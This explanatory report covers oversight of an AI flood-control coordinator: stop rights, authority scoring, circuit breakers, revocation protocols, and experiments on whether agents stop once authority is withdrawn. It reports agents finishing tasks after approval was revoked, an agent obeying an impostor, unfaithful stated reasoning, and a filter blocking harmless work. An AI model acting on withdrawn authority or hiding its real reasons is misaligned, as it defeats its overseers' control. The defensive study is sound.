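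The right to object also needs limits. If any downstream agent could cancel a spillway order, a pumping station's agent could protect its pumps by putting the town at risk. An objection from the engineer should cancel the order, but one from an agent should only pause it for a few minutes and call the engineer.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a similar division in California's oil refineries. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds. The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. This separates noticing a danger from deciding what to do about it, which is useful when the person closest to the problem can't see the rest of the plant.

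Perez argues that a stop button settles very little by itself. The rules must also establish what it can halt, who may use it, what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts. Deciding what to halt is hard. In a refinery, for example, cutting the power to a running process can cause the explosion or leak the operator wanted to prevent, so the refinery has to shut down in a set order. Likewise, the board should decide in advance whether each gate finishes its movement, holds its position or closes when someone stops A.

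The controllers also have to check who sent a stop command, because a coordinator that obeyed an impostor during a flood would be as dangerous as one that ignored its overseer. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to the owner's.

### When another agent is a real check

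A board that distrusts A may want to add more agents. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) provide a way to tell whether an added agent restrains anyone. They listed 599 outcomes that a coding agent might cause, such as deleting a file outside its workspace. They examined 13 configurations of three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, through source code and experiments. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest groups of participants that could cause it. A participant could be the user, the main assistant, another agent or a model that reviews requests.

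Under A's grant, neither A nor the engineer can order an evacuation without the other. Chen and colleagues call this authority separation. Authority replication occurs when A delegates control of the pump at station 3 to B, and B delegates it to C, because any of the three can then change the pump's speed alone.

AuthorityLens gives each participant a score. It gets 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, ½ if the smallest group that needs it has two members, ⅓ if that group has three, and 0 if it can't contribute. The final score is the average over all 599 outcomes. When Codex has to ask for approval, for example, its assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user:

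(318 + 279 × ½) ÷ 599 = 0.764

A copy of the assistant leaves this score unchanged, while a reviewer whose approval is necessary lowers it.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Average participants needed | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, normal or planning mode | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
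| Gemini, default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini, default with model review | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini, rarely asking the user | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini, rarely asking, with model review | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 |

Full access makes only two more outcomes possible for Codex. Its main effect is that 279 others no longer need approval. Each further assistant that Codex starts has the same score as the original, so a large team of assistants provides no more of a check than a single one.

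OpenCode's planning mode restricts the main agent's ordinary editing tool, but the agent can still edit files through the command line, so the restriction does not change which outcomes it can bring about. Gemini's planning mode also removes the command line, and the number of possible outcomes drops from 552 to 76. A limit on A must likewise cover every way A could bring about the outcome it is meant to prevent. Taking away A's direct control of a gate achieves little if A can still order the reservoir agent to open it.

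A reviewer can also have too much power. In one Codex configuration, a model reviews requests in place of the user and can cause 134 of the outcomes by itself. The board should let A's reviewers approve and refuse orders, but should not give them control of any gates or pumps.

These scores describe what could happen, not how often it does. Chen and colleagues may also have missed some routes, in which case fewer participants are necessary than the table shows. The biggest limitation for a designer is that AuthorityLens counts every necessary reviewer equally, however careless or dependent it is. Under the spillway rule, for example, A can't open the spillway until the warnings agent has sounded the alarm, which makes two necessary participants. But the warnings agent takes orders from A and will normally sound the alarm when A tells it to, so the requirement warns the town without restraining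 A.

Reviews, like votes, are weaker when the agents share a model. Törnberg therefore suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's assessment before the reviewers see one another's. Similarly, an agent that reviews A's spillway orders could write down its own estimate of the necessary release before it sees A's figure.

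### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures create expert agencies to make decisions that legislators don't understand well enough to make themselves, and then have to oversee those agencies despite knowing less. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American law about such agencies to suggest rules for delegating AI governance to AI systems. He calls the analysis preliminary, and its examples are not emergencies but decisions such as when to evaluate a new model for risks. Several of its lessons still apply to a coordinator.

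One approach is to delegate authority for a specific purpose and reserve some decisions. Congress, for example, must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be especially explicit about questions of major importance. "Protect the lower town first, then limit the damage to farmland" guides agent A much better than "manage the flood". If A might have to choose which of two towns to flood, the board should make that choice itself or set the priorities beforehand.

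A shouldn't have the last word on what its own grant allows. American courts used to defer to agencies' readings of the laws that gave them power, until the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that this left agencies with too much freedom and too little oversight. The same reasoning applies to A. The engineer can settle doubtful cases, and if she can't be reached, A should follow the narrower reading for anything irreversible.

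Courts often can't judge whether an expert decision was right, but they can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its reasons. These must be the reasons it had when it made the decision, not ones it thought of later. Caputo wants similar requirements for AI systems. For A, this could mean a short note before each major order that lists the readings, the alternatives it rejected and the river level it expects afterwards. A review of these notes would come after the event, as it does for break-glass access to medical records.

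The note's weakness is that A's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Caputo is hopeful that techniques for examining a model's internal workings and written reasoning could eventually reveal more than people can learn about a human agency. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that a model's written thoughts don't always match its internal state. For now, the expected river level is probably the most useful part of the note, because the reviewer can compare it with the gauge an hour later without trusting A's explanation.

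American agencies must also give the public notice of a proposed rule and a chance to comment. Caputo values this partly because the people affected often have local knowledge. A pumping-station agent may detect that one of its pumps is overheating, which A can't see from the river data. A can't hold a long consultation during a flood, but a few minutes' notice before a large change would give such an agent time to report the problem.

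### How much can one person watch?

The duty engineer would not have time to review every change if A used its full grant. The grant allows 90 gate changes and 120 changes of pump speed over six hours, an average of 35 an hour. If each review takes two minutes, an hour's changes would take her 70 minutes to review. By the end of the six hours she would be an hour behind, even if A spread its orders evenly and she did nothing else. She also has to answer the evacuation request, which may arrive while she is reviewing a pump change.

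*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists this kind of overload, in which oversight can be overwhelmed before humans can intervene, among the ways groups of agents fail. Tomašev and colleagues compare the problem to a manager's span of control, the number of workers one person can supervise effectively. They want designers to work out how many agents an expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors.

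More approval requests can make oversight worse. Chen and colleagues note that human approvers accept most of the permission requests they receive. Some of those requests are no doubt harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but it gives little reason to assume that approvers think carefully about each one. Perez adds that people tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and that their attention fades when they rarely have to step in. If something goes wrong, the person who approved the request may be blamed despite having had little real control.

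The engineer could instead review each of the six reservoirs and pumping stations as a whole, which would take half of every hour at five minutes each. She would check whether the changes at a station made sense together, and open individual orders only when something looked wrong. Reid and colleagues point out that agents work best where errors surface quickly, whereas in long-term planning early mistakes compound. She would therefore probably do better to review A's plan for the next two hours than its last pump adjustment.

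Some errors will get through, especially a small harmful change hidden among routine ones. A tired engineer probably won't catch these, so the controllers' fixed limits on gates and pumps have to stop them.

### Automatic circuit breakers

Software can watch every order without getting tired. Tomašev and colleagues propose "algorithmic circuit breakers", which would work on A as follows.

1. A system keeps a reputation score for A, based on a verifiable record of its past work, while a separate detector looks for unusual behaviour.
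2. If the score drops suddenly or the detector flags something suspicious, the circuit breaker trips.
3. The system immediately cancels the active tokens along the whole delegation chain, so that B and C lose their authority together with A.

This is fast and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem. But Tomašev and colleagues present it as part of a general framework and don't specify the thresholds, and a crisis makes it very hard to find good ones.

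Suppose the detector checks A once a minute and wrongly flags it in one check out of a thousand. Over six hours, which is 360 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.999³⁶⁰ ≈ 30%

That is already too high for a system that removes the coordinator. The detector was probably trained on data from quiet weeks, so a coordinator that opens three reservoirs at once will register as unusual. If the false-alarm rate rises to one check in a hundred, the chance of wrongly removing A rises to 97%.

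Requiring two flags in a row would cut this to about 3.5% if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because whatever looked strange at 14:05 will usually still look strange at 14:06.

A reputation score based on results has a similar weakness. During a severe flood, fields go under water and pumps fail even when the coordinator makes good decisions, so its score would fall just when the group most needs someone in charge. The score should compare the coordinator's results with what was achievable, which is difficult to calculate during the flood.

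Tomašev and colleagues recognise that automatic reactions can be excessive. When discussing task reassignment, they warn that a single failure could set off a cascade of changes, and they suggest cooldown periods and smaller adjustments to reputation. They also say the response to a failure should depend on whether its effects are reversible. Applying these ideas to the circuit breaker too would make it much safer.

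If the pattern of orders is unusual, the system could simply alert the engineer. If the river also departs from A's forecast, the system could suspend A's power to open the spillway or delegate further, but let A keep running the pumps. Cancelling all of A's authority would require stronger evidence, such as proof that someone else is using A's key. Cancelling A's tokens does not control the flood, so the next agent on the board's list should be ready to take over.

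Even a partial suspension can do harm if the spillway needs to open, so the engineer must be able to lift the suspension at once. The board should test the detector on recorded floods as well as ordinary days, and protect the gauges and logs that feed it, because anyone who can falsify them could remove the coordinator.

### When nobody uses the stop

Even a well-designed stop control may go unused. Perez describes how a man became caught at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. Passengers passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though two accidents can't prove that the campaign worked.

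In aviation, a landing approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast or too high at a set point before landing. The pilots are normally supposed to climb away and try again, which is called a go-around. According to Perez, they do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

Perez takes the figure from Blajev and Curtis (2017), *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a final report for the Flight Safety Foundation. The foundation's announcement, *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), gives the same figure and puts unstable approaches at about 4% of the total. The figure is older than the report. An earlier Flight Safety Foundation article attributes a range of 2% to 3% to studies by Airbus and the US Federal Aviation Administration. AIN's *study too many pilots continue unstabilized approaches* (2013) covered the project's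 preliminary findings, which put the figure at 4%. The exact figure is uncertain and may have changed since, but by all these estimates pilots rarely went around.

These figures imply that about 40,000 in every million approaches are unstable, and that pilots break off only 1,200 of those. Nearly all the others land safely, which probably teaches pilots that the rule is too cautious. The foundation's president told AIN that crews often continue because they have enough confidence in the aircraft or the situation. A duty engineer who has watched A handle five floods well may come to have the same confidence in A.

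A go-around requires a crew to abandon its own landing, so the figure is better evidence against relying on A to stop itself than against relying on the engineer. Many accidents would also still happen if crews followed the rule about unstable approaches more often. In *Go Around Decision Making & Execution Project* (2017), a paper for a regional aviation safety meeting, the foundation estimated that a go-around could have prevented 83% of the accidents over 16 years in which aircraft ran off the runway. But just over half of these accidents followed a stable approach, so the rule would not have required a go-around.

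Perez notes that aviation has turned to automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. The flood group could go further and make stopping the default for the most dangerous powers. If the river rose half a metre above A's forecast, the engineer would have to choose between "continue" and "stop". If she didn't answer within five minutes, A would keep control of the pumps but couldn't open the spillway until someone confirmed its plan. The board would have to weigh this safeguard against the danger of leaving the spillway shut, and set the forecast margin wide enough that the engineer isn't asked every hour.

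The board can also measure its own version of the go-around rate before the flood season by running simulated floods in which the coordinator sometimes makes serious mistakes, and recording how often the engineer stops it and how long she takes. In some of the simulations, the coordinator's plan should be unusual but correct, because an engineer who stops every unusual plan would do well on a test that contained only bad plans.

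## Withdrawing authority from a chain of agents

Suppose the duty engineer decides at 14:00, four hours before the grant expires, that A's plan is dangerous, and the board withdraws A's authority. As a result of A's earlier actions, B and C hold tokens derived from A's, and a change of pump speed for station 3 is waiting in a message queue. A timer will open the gate at reservoir 2 at 14:30, and A has reserved half of the storage basin for the water this releases.

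The board can cancel A's task, end the process that runs A, or revoke A's token. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) examine what remains after each measure. In the flood example, the following would remain.

| Measure | What it achieves | What can still act |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel A's task | A's software accepts a request to stop | Work that A has already passed to B, C or a queue |
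| End A's process | A's program stops running | B and C, the timer at reservoir 2, the queued message |
| Revoke A's token | Equipment that checks the token refuses it | Tokens derived from it, orders that equipment has already accepted, the basin reservation |

Two common standards define cancellation only as a request that the remote system tries to honour: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents pass tasks to one another. This is reasonable because it may be too late to stop some of the work, but a reply confirming the cancellation is not evidence that the work has ended.

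Zhou and Zhang point out two more problems that can remain after authority is withdrawn. An agent can keep using a stored copy of data after losing access to the source, and it can retry an action when nobody knows whether the first attempt worked. For example, if an agent opens a gate by ten centimetres and the confirmation is lost, a retry might open it another ten centimetres.

Even all three measures together can fail. In Zhu and Wang's counterexample, two independent sources of authority, or roots, support a remote worker. Work under one root has put a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with an outside service. Whoever controls that root then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the token that started the work and sees the local process end. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker can still turn the reservation into a real transaction.

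Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but it would also end legitimate work under the other root. Leaving the worker running because the other root still supports it would let it use that root's authority to complete the cancelled transaction, which Zhu and Wang call laundering. The board must therefore determine which agents should lose authority, then deal with everything those agents have already started.

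### Whom a revocation should reach

Database designers had to decide which users should lose access long before anyone built AI agents. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies the ways to withdraw access by three choices, which combine into eight types of revocation. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) later turned this classification into rules that a computer can run. Here is what each choice means if A withdraws B's authority over the pumps.

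| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation: does it affect agents further down? | Local | C keeps its authority, which now comes directly from A |
| | Global | C loses any authority that it held only through B |
| Dominance: does it override other grants to B? | Weak | B keeps authority that it also received from another agent, D |
| | Strong | B loses that authority too, if D's own authority depends on A |
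| Resilience: does the grant stay on record? | Delete | The system removes the grant, and B needs a new one to return |
| | Negative | The system blocks the grant until someone lifts the block |

The right type of revocation depends on why the authority is being withdrawn. Cramer and colleagues compare an employee who moves to another job with one who has abused his rights. The people whom the first employee authorised should normally keep their access, while the second employee's authorisations are suspect. Likewise, if B is running out of battery, A should use a local revocation so that C can carry on. If B has been sending dangerous orders, a global revocation is safer, because B may have had no good reason to authorise C.

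In a local revocation, the system deletes A's grant to B. If B can then no longer delegate, the system also deletes the grants B made and reissues them in A's name. With signed tokens, C would need a new token from A, because the old chain runs through B. A also becomes responsible for grants that it may never have examined.

A strong revocation also removes grants that other agents made using authority from the revoking agent. Suppose A authorised B and D to help with the pumps, and D also authorised B. If A deletes only its own grant to B, B keeps the authority it got from D. A strong revocation removes D's grant to B too, because D's authority over the pumps comes only from A. It cannot remove a grant made by someone whose authority does not depend on A, such as the human operator of a pumping station.

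Blocking a grant is useful when the engineer suspects B but isn't sure. While the block lasts, the grants B made stop working too, unless the agents below have another source of authority. If the strange orders turn out to come from a faulty gauge, she lifts the block and the old chain works again. When she lifts a local block, the system must also remove the replacement grants that kept C working, so it has to label them when it creates them.

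Hagström and colleagues left open whether a block should override a permission from someone else. Under the rule Cramer and colleagues chose, a block from A disables only A's own grant to B and leaves anyone else's permission in place. If the board wants one block from the engineer to stop an agent completely, it needs the opposite rule and should write it into the grant beforehand.

### Withdrawing one link

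Suppose B delegated authority over the pump at station 3 to C during the flood, and the station's human operator also gave C that authority directly. C has in turn authorised a program, run by the valve's manufacturer, to adjust the station's inlet valve. The engineer now tells the board to withdraw B's grant to C.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for such cases. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of valid grants connects it to a root. Let G be the network of grants, e the link that someone withdraws, and reach(G) the set of agents that such a chain connects to a root. The agents that lose authority are those in reach(G) that are missing after the withdrawal:

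reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

(The backslash means "without".) The program follows all the grants from the roots, removes the link, follows them again and compares the two results.

| Links withdrawn | Who loses authority over station 3's pump or valve |
|---|---|
| Board to A | A and B |
| A to B | B |
| B to C | Nobody |
| Operator to C | Nobody |
| B to C and operator to C | C and the valve program |

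In the older classification, this is a weak global delete. VERA applies it to agents from different organisations and adds signed evidence of who should lose authority.

The calculation has to treat each permission separately. If the operator lets C run the pump at up to 60% of full speed and B lets C run it at up to 100%, withdrawing B's grant should leave C with the operator's 60% limit. A program that recorded only "C may control the pump" would leave C with too much authority.

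Simpler rules err by withdrawing too much authority or too little. Cancelling everything below the withdrawn link would stop C and the valve program, although the operator wants both to keep working. Cancelling only the agents in the board's own register could miss the manufacturer's program when it should lose its authority.

To see how often this happens, Liu and colleagues recorded 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building groups of agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. Across 1,960 withdrawals of a single link, cancelling everything below the link gave the correct result 35.7% of the time, and cancelling within one organisation did so 49.0% of the time. VERA's rule was correct every time, but the researchers also used it to define the correct result. They designed the workflows themselves and ran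 each combination 20 times, so the percentages show that the simpler rules can fail badly, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

A pump controller can check VERA's result without asking a central server. It receives two lists, which together must match an official roster. The first lists the agents that keep their authority, each with a signed chain back to a root. The second lists the agents that lose it, each with a signed record of every grant that agent has accepted. Every grant still in force on those records must come from another agent on the second list. The records stop someone from hiding the operator's grant to make C look cut off. In the LangGraph runs, the checking program rejected all 260 attempts to hide a grant.

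The rule works only where either source of authority is enough on its own. An evacuation needs authority from both A and the engineer, so it must no longer be allowed when either withdraws. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such arrangements need a different calculation.

### Why two withdrawals can do more than the sum of each

In the last row of the table above, withdrawing only B's grant to C or only the operator's removes nobody's authority, but withdrawing both leaves C and the valve program with none.

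Suppose the two withdrawals arrive together. The engineer has lost confidence in the whole chain, and the operator is evacuating the station and wants the pump to stop. One server calculates the effect of removing only B's grant, and another calculates the effect of removing only the operator's. In each result, C still has the other grant. If the board simply combines the two results, C keeps running with no valid grant from anyone.

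Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40,000 sets of two to four links in randomly generated networks. In about 21% of cases, combining the separate answers missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority. Most misses were small, and the largest was five agents. We can't infer much from random networks about how often real groups will hit the problem, but simultaneous withdrawals are common when something has gone wrong, for example after a key is stolen or when a whole project is shut down.

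The correct method is to remove all the withdrawn links from the network and then run the calculation once. Handling the withdrawals one at a time also works, provided each calculation starts from the network left by the previous one. It fails if two servers work from the same old copy of the network.

VERA doesn't send out notice of the withdrawal. A pump that hasn't received notice will keep carrying out C's commands, and the calculation doesn't affect A's queued message or the timer at reservoir 2.

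### Closing a root, step by step

Zhu and Wang's protocol deals with these leftovers. In this example, the board's emergency grant to A would be one root, and the operator's authority over station 3 would be another. Each root has a number that goes up when someone retires the root, much like the term numbers that keep an old coordinator's orders from reaching a gate. If A's grant has the number 7, the withdrawal would go as follows.

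1. The board closes the old root. At 14:00:00 its ledger, the authoritative record of grants, marks number 7 as retired and moves to 8. In the same transaction it fixes a list of all the equipment and message channels that A's authority could reach, and a list of the messages already on their way under number 7.
2. New grants stop. From that moment the system that issues tokens refuses to create, extend or widen anything under number 7. A can't answer the withdrawal by recruiting more agents, although tokens that it has already passed on still work.
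3. Each gate and pump installs a fence. If station 3 does so at 14:00:09, it refuses an order under number 7 that arrives a second later. An order that it accepted at 14:00:05 stands, and the station must provide a signed receipt for it.
4. The board accounts for every message in transit. Each must end in one of three ways: the recipient accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. When the queued speed change reaches station 3 at 14:02, the fence refuses it and that entry is closed.
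5. Work with independent authority moves to its other root. The system checks that the operator's grant is current and covers the work C still has to do, then switches C to it in a single step.
6. Each installation signs a report. A separate verifier checks that all the reports concern the same withdrawal and that nothing remains open, and only then issues a certificate.

The timer at reservoir 2 will still go off at 14:30, but the gate will not open because the order carries the old number. The controller of the storage basin has to release A's reservation or make it unusable before it can report that it has finished.

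Step 5 is necessary because C was using the board's authority until then, and having a grant from the operator doesn't by itself switch C's work to that grant. The switch can't widen what C is doing, and the work must fit within the operator's grant. If C was running the pump at 90% and the operator allows only 60%, the work at 90% has to stop. The valve program doesn't switch automatically with C, so the system must move it in the same transaction or authorise it separately. Work that needed authority from both the board and the operator can't continue under the operator's grant alone and must end.

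Tracking each message individually also prevents the protocol from overlooking one in transit. One station can report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another can report an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives. Both reports are true, but neither accounts for the message. Comparing the totals sent and received wouldn't be reliable either, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out. The protocol therefore gives each message its own identity and requires exactly one recorded ending for it.

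None of this undoes what A has already done. If a gate accepted A's order to open before the gate's fence went up, the order was past its commit point, and the certificate may be issued while the gate is still open. Someone with current authority has to decide whether to close the gate.

### Why waiting never counts as success

The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that A's old grant can no longer cause any new action on the listed equipment, and that every relevant order accepted before a fence went up has a receipt. "Not quiescent" means that the verifier found something still open, such as an unanswered message. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. A known problem takes priority over missing or contradictory evidence, so if one pump is definitely still obeying A, the verdict is "not quiescent" even if three others haven't replied.

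Suppose station 3 goes silent at 14:01. It may have installed its fence and then lost its radio, or it may have lost its radio first and still be obeying C. The two cases look identical from the board's side, even an hour later. Zhu and Wang therefore don't count a missing answer as success on the basis of a timeout, a run of failed retries, a majority vote or an agent's own claim to have stopped.

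Unlike a timeout, the end of a lease makes the pump itself stop accepting A's authority. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if the clock is trustworthy, its possible error is known, and the expiry also covers derived work. There is a strong argument for putting a short lease on any installation that a flood might cut off, because without one the verdict could stay indeterminate for hours.

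The board still has to act in the meantime. It could let the next coordinator direct the installations with confirmed fences. It could also plan as if station 3 might do anything within its physical limits, and send someone there. It should not record the withdrawal as complete just because a new coordinator has started work.

### What the tests and the proof cover

Zhu and Wang built a prototype and wrote down the expected outcomes of 17 cases before running them. All 17 outcomes matched. In the most informative cases, a worker that had already scheduled an action acknowledged a request to cancel it, then attempted it anyway.

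| What the controller did | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Requested cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Also closed the root, but installed no fence | 1 of 1 |
| Closed the root and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the fence well, since the worker behaved the same way each time. The fence also held after a restart and against a second process that had opened the records before the withdrawal. The two cases with missing evidence stayed indeterminate. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered and resealed to look consistent.

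These are tests of whether the program follows its own design. Everything ran locally with harmless, simulated actions, and no outside service took part. The wider guarantee comes from a mathematical proof, which holds only under several assumptions:

- The board's list includes every route by which A's authority could cause an action.
- Every piece of work carries an accurate record of the authority it depends on.
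- Every listed controller can install a fence and applies it reliably, even after a crash.
- The system can trace every message between installations.
- Nobody has stolen the signing keys or taken over a controller.

A complete list of installations is probably the hardest requirement to meet. If the list omits an old radio control for a sluice, the verifier could issue a certificate even though A can still open the sluice. A listed installation that can't install a fence or report its state causes less trouble, because the verdict then stays indeterminate.

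Accurate records matter most for orders that other agents carry out for A. A fence, like the limits in A's grant, can stop these orders only if each one names the grant as its basis.

The proof rules out false certificates under its assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee that a true one will ever arrive, because a permanently disconnected station can delay it forever.

### Proof that the gates obeyed

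Two of VERA's designers later co-wrote *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026), which considers when a withdrawal is complete and divides it into six stages. For the flood example, we assume that the board sends its notices through relay stations, each of which serves several gates and pumps.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The board has recorded the withdrawal |
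| C1 | Its server has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | The relay has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The relay has verified and stored the notice |
| C4 | Every gate and pump has confirmed that it now refuses A's authority |
| C5 | No gate or pump has acted on that authority during a set observation period |

Liu and colleagues count a withdrawal as complete only when it has C0, plus C4 and C5 for every gate and pump. They treat C1 to C3 as signs of progress, because a relay can store the notice safely and then fail to pass it on, and up to C3 nobody can tell this failure from success.

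The researchers produced that failure on 16 cloud machines, with two relays that each served four tool gateways. They blocked one relay's connection to its gateways but left everything else working. The relay still acknowledged and stored every notice, while its four gateways went on accepting calls under the withdrawn authority. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 calls got through, and every one changed a file or a database. When they restored the connection, no calls got through. A second set of machines gave identical results.

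The share was about half because of how the researchers divided the calls between the relays, so it does not estimate how often revocations fail. The experiment does show that a withdrawal can be "delivered and stored" while half the system does not apply it. The same thing happened when a live agent chose its own calls. After the incomplete withdrawal, 344 calls went through and caused 145 changes, while gateways that had received the notice rejected all 31 later calls.

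Confirmation from every gate is still not quite enough, because a gate might confirm and then open anyway. Liu and colleagues therefore looked at the files and database records themselves and did not rely on the gateways' replies. In a set of eight test cases, only one of which was a true completion, a rule that stopped at C3 wrongly reported success seven times. A rule that stopped at C4 did so five times, and the full rule never did. (The researchers devised the cases and chose the correct answers, so this is a check on the logic.)

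The equivalent at a reservoir is a position sensor on the gate, or a flow meter downstream, that doesn't depend on the gate's controller. If a sensor detects a movement that A's withdrawn authority caused, a late confirmation from the controller shouldn't erase the failure from the record. The board also has to keep watching for long enough. If it stopped at 14:15, it could declare the withdrawal complete 15 minutes before A's timer was due to open the gate at reservoir 2.

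This standard and Zhu and Wang's can give different results for an order that a pump accepts after the board's decision but before the pump's own fence. Zhu and Wang allow the order if the pump provides a receipt. Liu and colleagues' rule counts it as a violation if it takes effect within the observation period. The board needs to know both whether the order has a receipt and when it took effect, because an order with a receipt can still flood a field.

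The sender in these experiments marked a notice as delivered once the relay acknowledged it, so recipients that had missed the notice could not retrieve it by asking again. The board's server should keep each notice open until the gates themselves have confirmed it. An independent repair route also helps. In a simulation where an operator suppressed a fifth of deliveries, direct notices combined with such a route let through 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways checked a shared log. When the operator suppressed half, the combination let through only 1.7 but exceeded the researchers' preset message limit.

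### Telling people outside the group

A fence on every gate doesn't stop A from ordering equipment by email. Suppose A hired four mobile pumps from a local firm at 13:00, and the board accepted them. At 14:05 the firm receives an order for six more, which A wrote before the withdrawal. The firm has no reason to think anything has changed, so it loads the pumps and sends a bill.

In law, the board may have to pay, because A's apparent authority can outlast its actual authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879). A man presented someone to a trader as his agent and then became insane, which ended the agent's actual authority. The trader, unaware of this, kept dealing with the agent, and the court held the man to those dealings. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, the end of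 actual authority also does not by itself end apparent authority.

Blycha and colleagues apply this rule to AI agents. Courts may not adopt it in exactly that form, but a board would be unwise to assume it won't apply. An agent can deal with many firms in the time a person takes to write one letter, so a delay between withdrawing its authority and giving notice can be expensive.

They propose to close most of the gap in software. Each firm would run a program that checks an agent's credential before every transaction. When the board withdrew A's authority, notice would go straight to those programs, which would then refuse A's credential. A log would record separately when A's authority legally ended, when A actually stopped, and when the notice reached each firm. A contract between the board and the firm could provide that such a notice counts as legal notice, and settle who bears any loss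 in between.

This would work best for firms that had already signed such a contract. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that, for everyone else, whether an entry in a public register counts as notice depends on legislation. They are also promoting their own architecture, one part of which is the subject of a patent application, and they list empirical validation among the open questions.

The board can do much of this with ordinary means. Before the flood season, it can tell suppliers that a coordinator's authority may end at any time, and that any order above a certain value is valid only after they call a number that the board answers. It can keep a list of every outsider A deals with and notify all of them as soon as it closes the grant. Residents need to hear too, because if A's last public message was an instruction to a town to stay indoors, people will keep following it until the warnings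 agent, or a person, tells them who is now in charge and whether it still applies.

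## Testing whether agents stop when their authority ends

Suppose the engineer withdraws A's authority at 14:00, while A is preparing an order to open the spillway. The spillway may stay shut because A received notice of the withdrawal and dropped the order, because the spillway's controller refused the order, or because A's software crashed. A test that records only the spillway's position can't distinguish these cases, yet only the controller's refusal would protect the town from a coordinator that ignores a withdrawal.

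A useful test checks separately whether the agent learns that its authority has ended, whether it then stops, and whether the equipment rejects its orders if it doesn't, because each failure needs a different repair. If A never heard about the withdrawal, the board needs a better way to notify it. If A heard and carried on, the board needs clearer instructions or a different coordinator. If the spillway controller still carried out A's orders, the board has to fix the controller, however well A usually behaves.

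### What agents do after a withdrawal

Santos-Grueiro, who also designed PORTICO, tested five models on 18 tasks in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026). In each task, an agent read some records, prepared a change and wrote it to a service. Its instructions allowed the change only while the owner's approval was in force and the conditions under which the owner had given it still held.

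Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval, cancelled the agent's branch of the work, or changed a fact the approval depended on, such as the version of the record. Each model faced 36 of these changes, two per task, under each of three conditions: it received no signal, it received a notice with the result of its preparation, or it had a tool to check the status of its authority at any time. In the runs below, the services didn't check for authority, so nothing prevented an agent from going ahead. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

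| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's interface blocked many requests under its cybersecurity rules, which also block harmless work. It blocked every run of three tasks and no run of six others, so the remaining runs aren't a random sample. Fable's figures therefore can't be compared directly with the rest.

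Ignorance explains much of the apparently widespread disobedience in the results without a signal. In 22 of the 36 changes, the owner withdrew the approval or cancelled the branch, and the agent couldn't discover this with its ordinary tools. It could avoid an unauthorised change only by failing to finish the task. A coordinator that has lost contact with the board is in the same position, and improving its character would not help.

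The other 14 changes are better evidence about the agents, because the agents could have discovered them by rereading the records. GPT still made an unauthorised change in 8 of these 14 cases, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11, Gemma in 13, and Fable in 6 of the 11 it could attempt. The agents mostly relied on what they had read earlier.

A notice nearly solved the problem for GPT, Sonnet and Fable. Qwen did worse, partly because in 12 of its 15 failures it sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. Gemma's failures are more worrying because some happened even though the notice arrived in time. Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs that were identical until the owner's change, with the notice in one run of each pair arriving before the agent had written anything. Gemma went ahead in all 32 runs without a notice and in 8 of the 32 with one.

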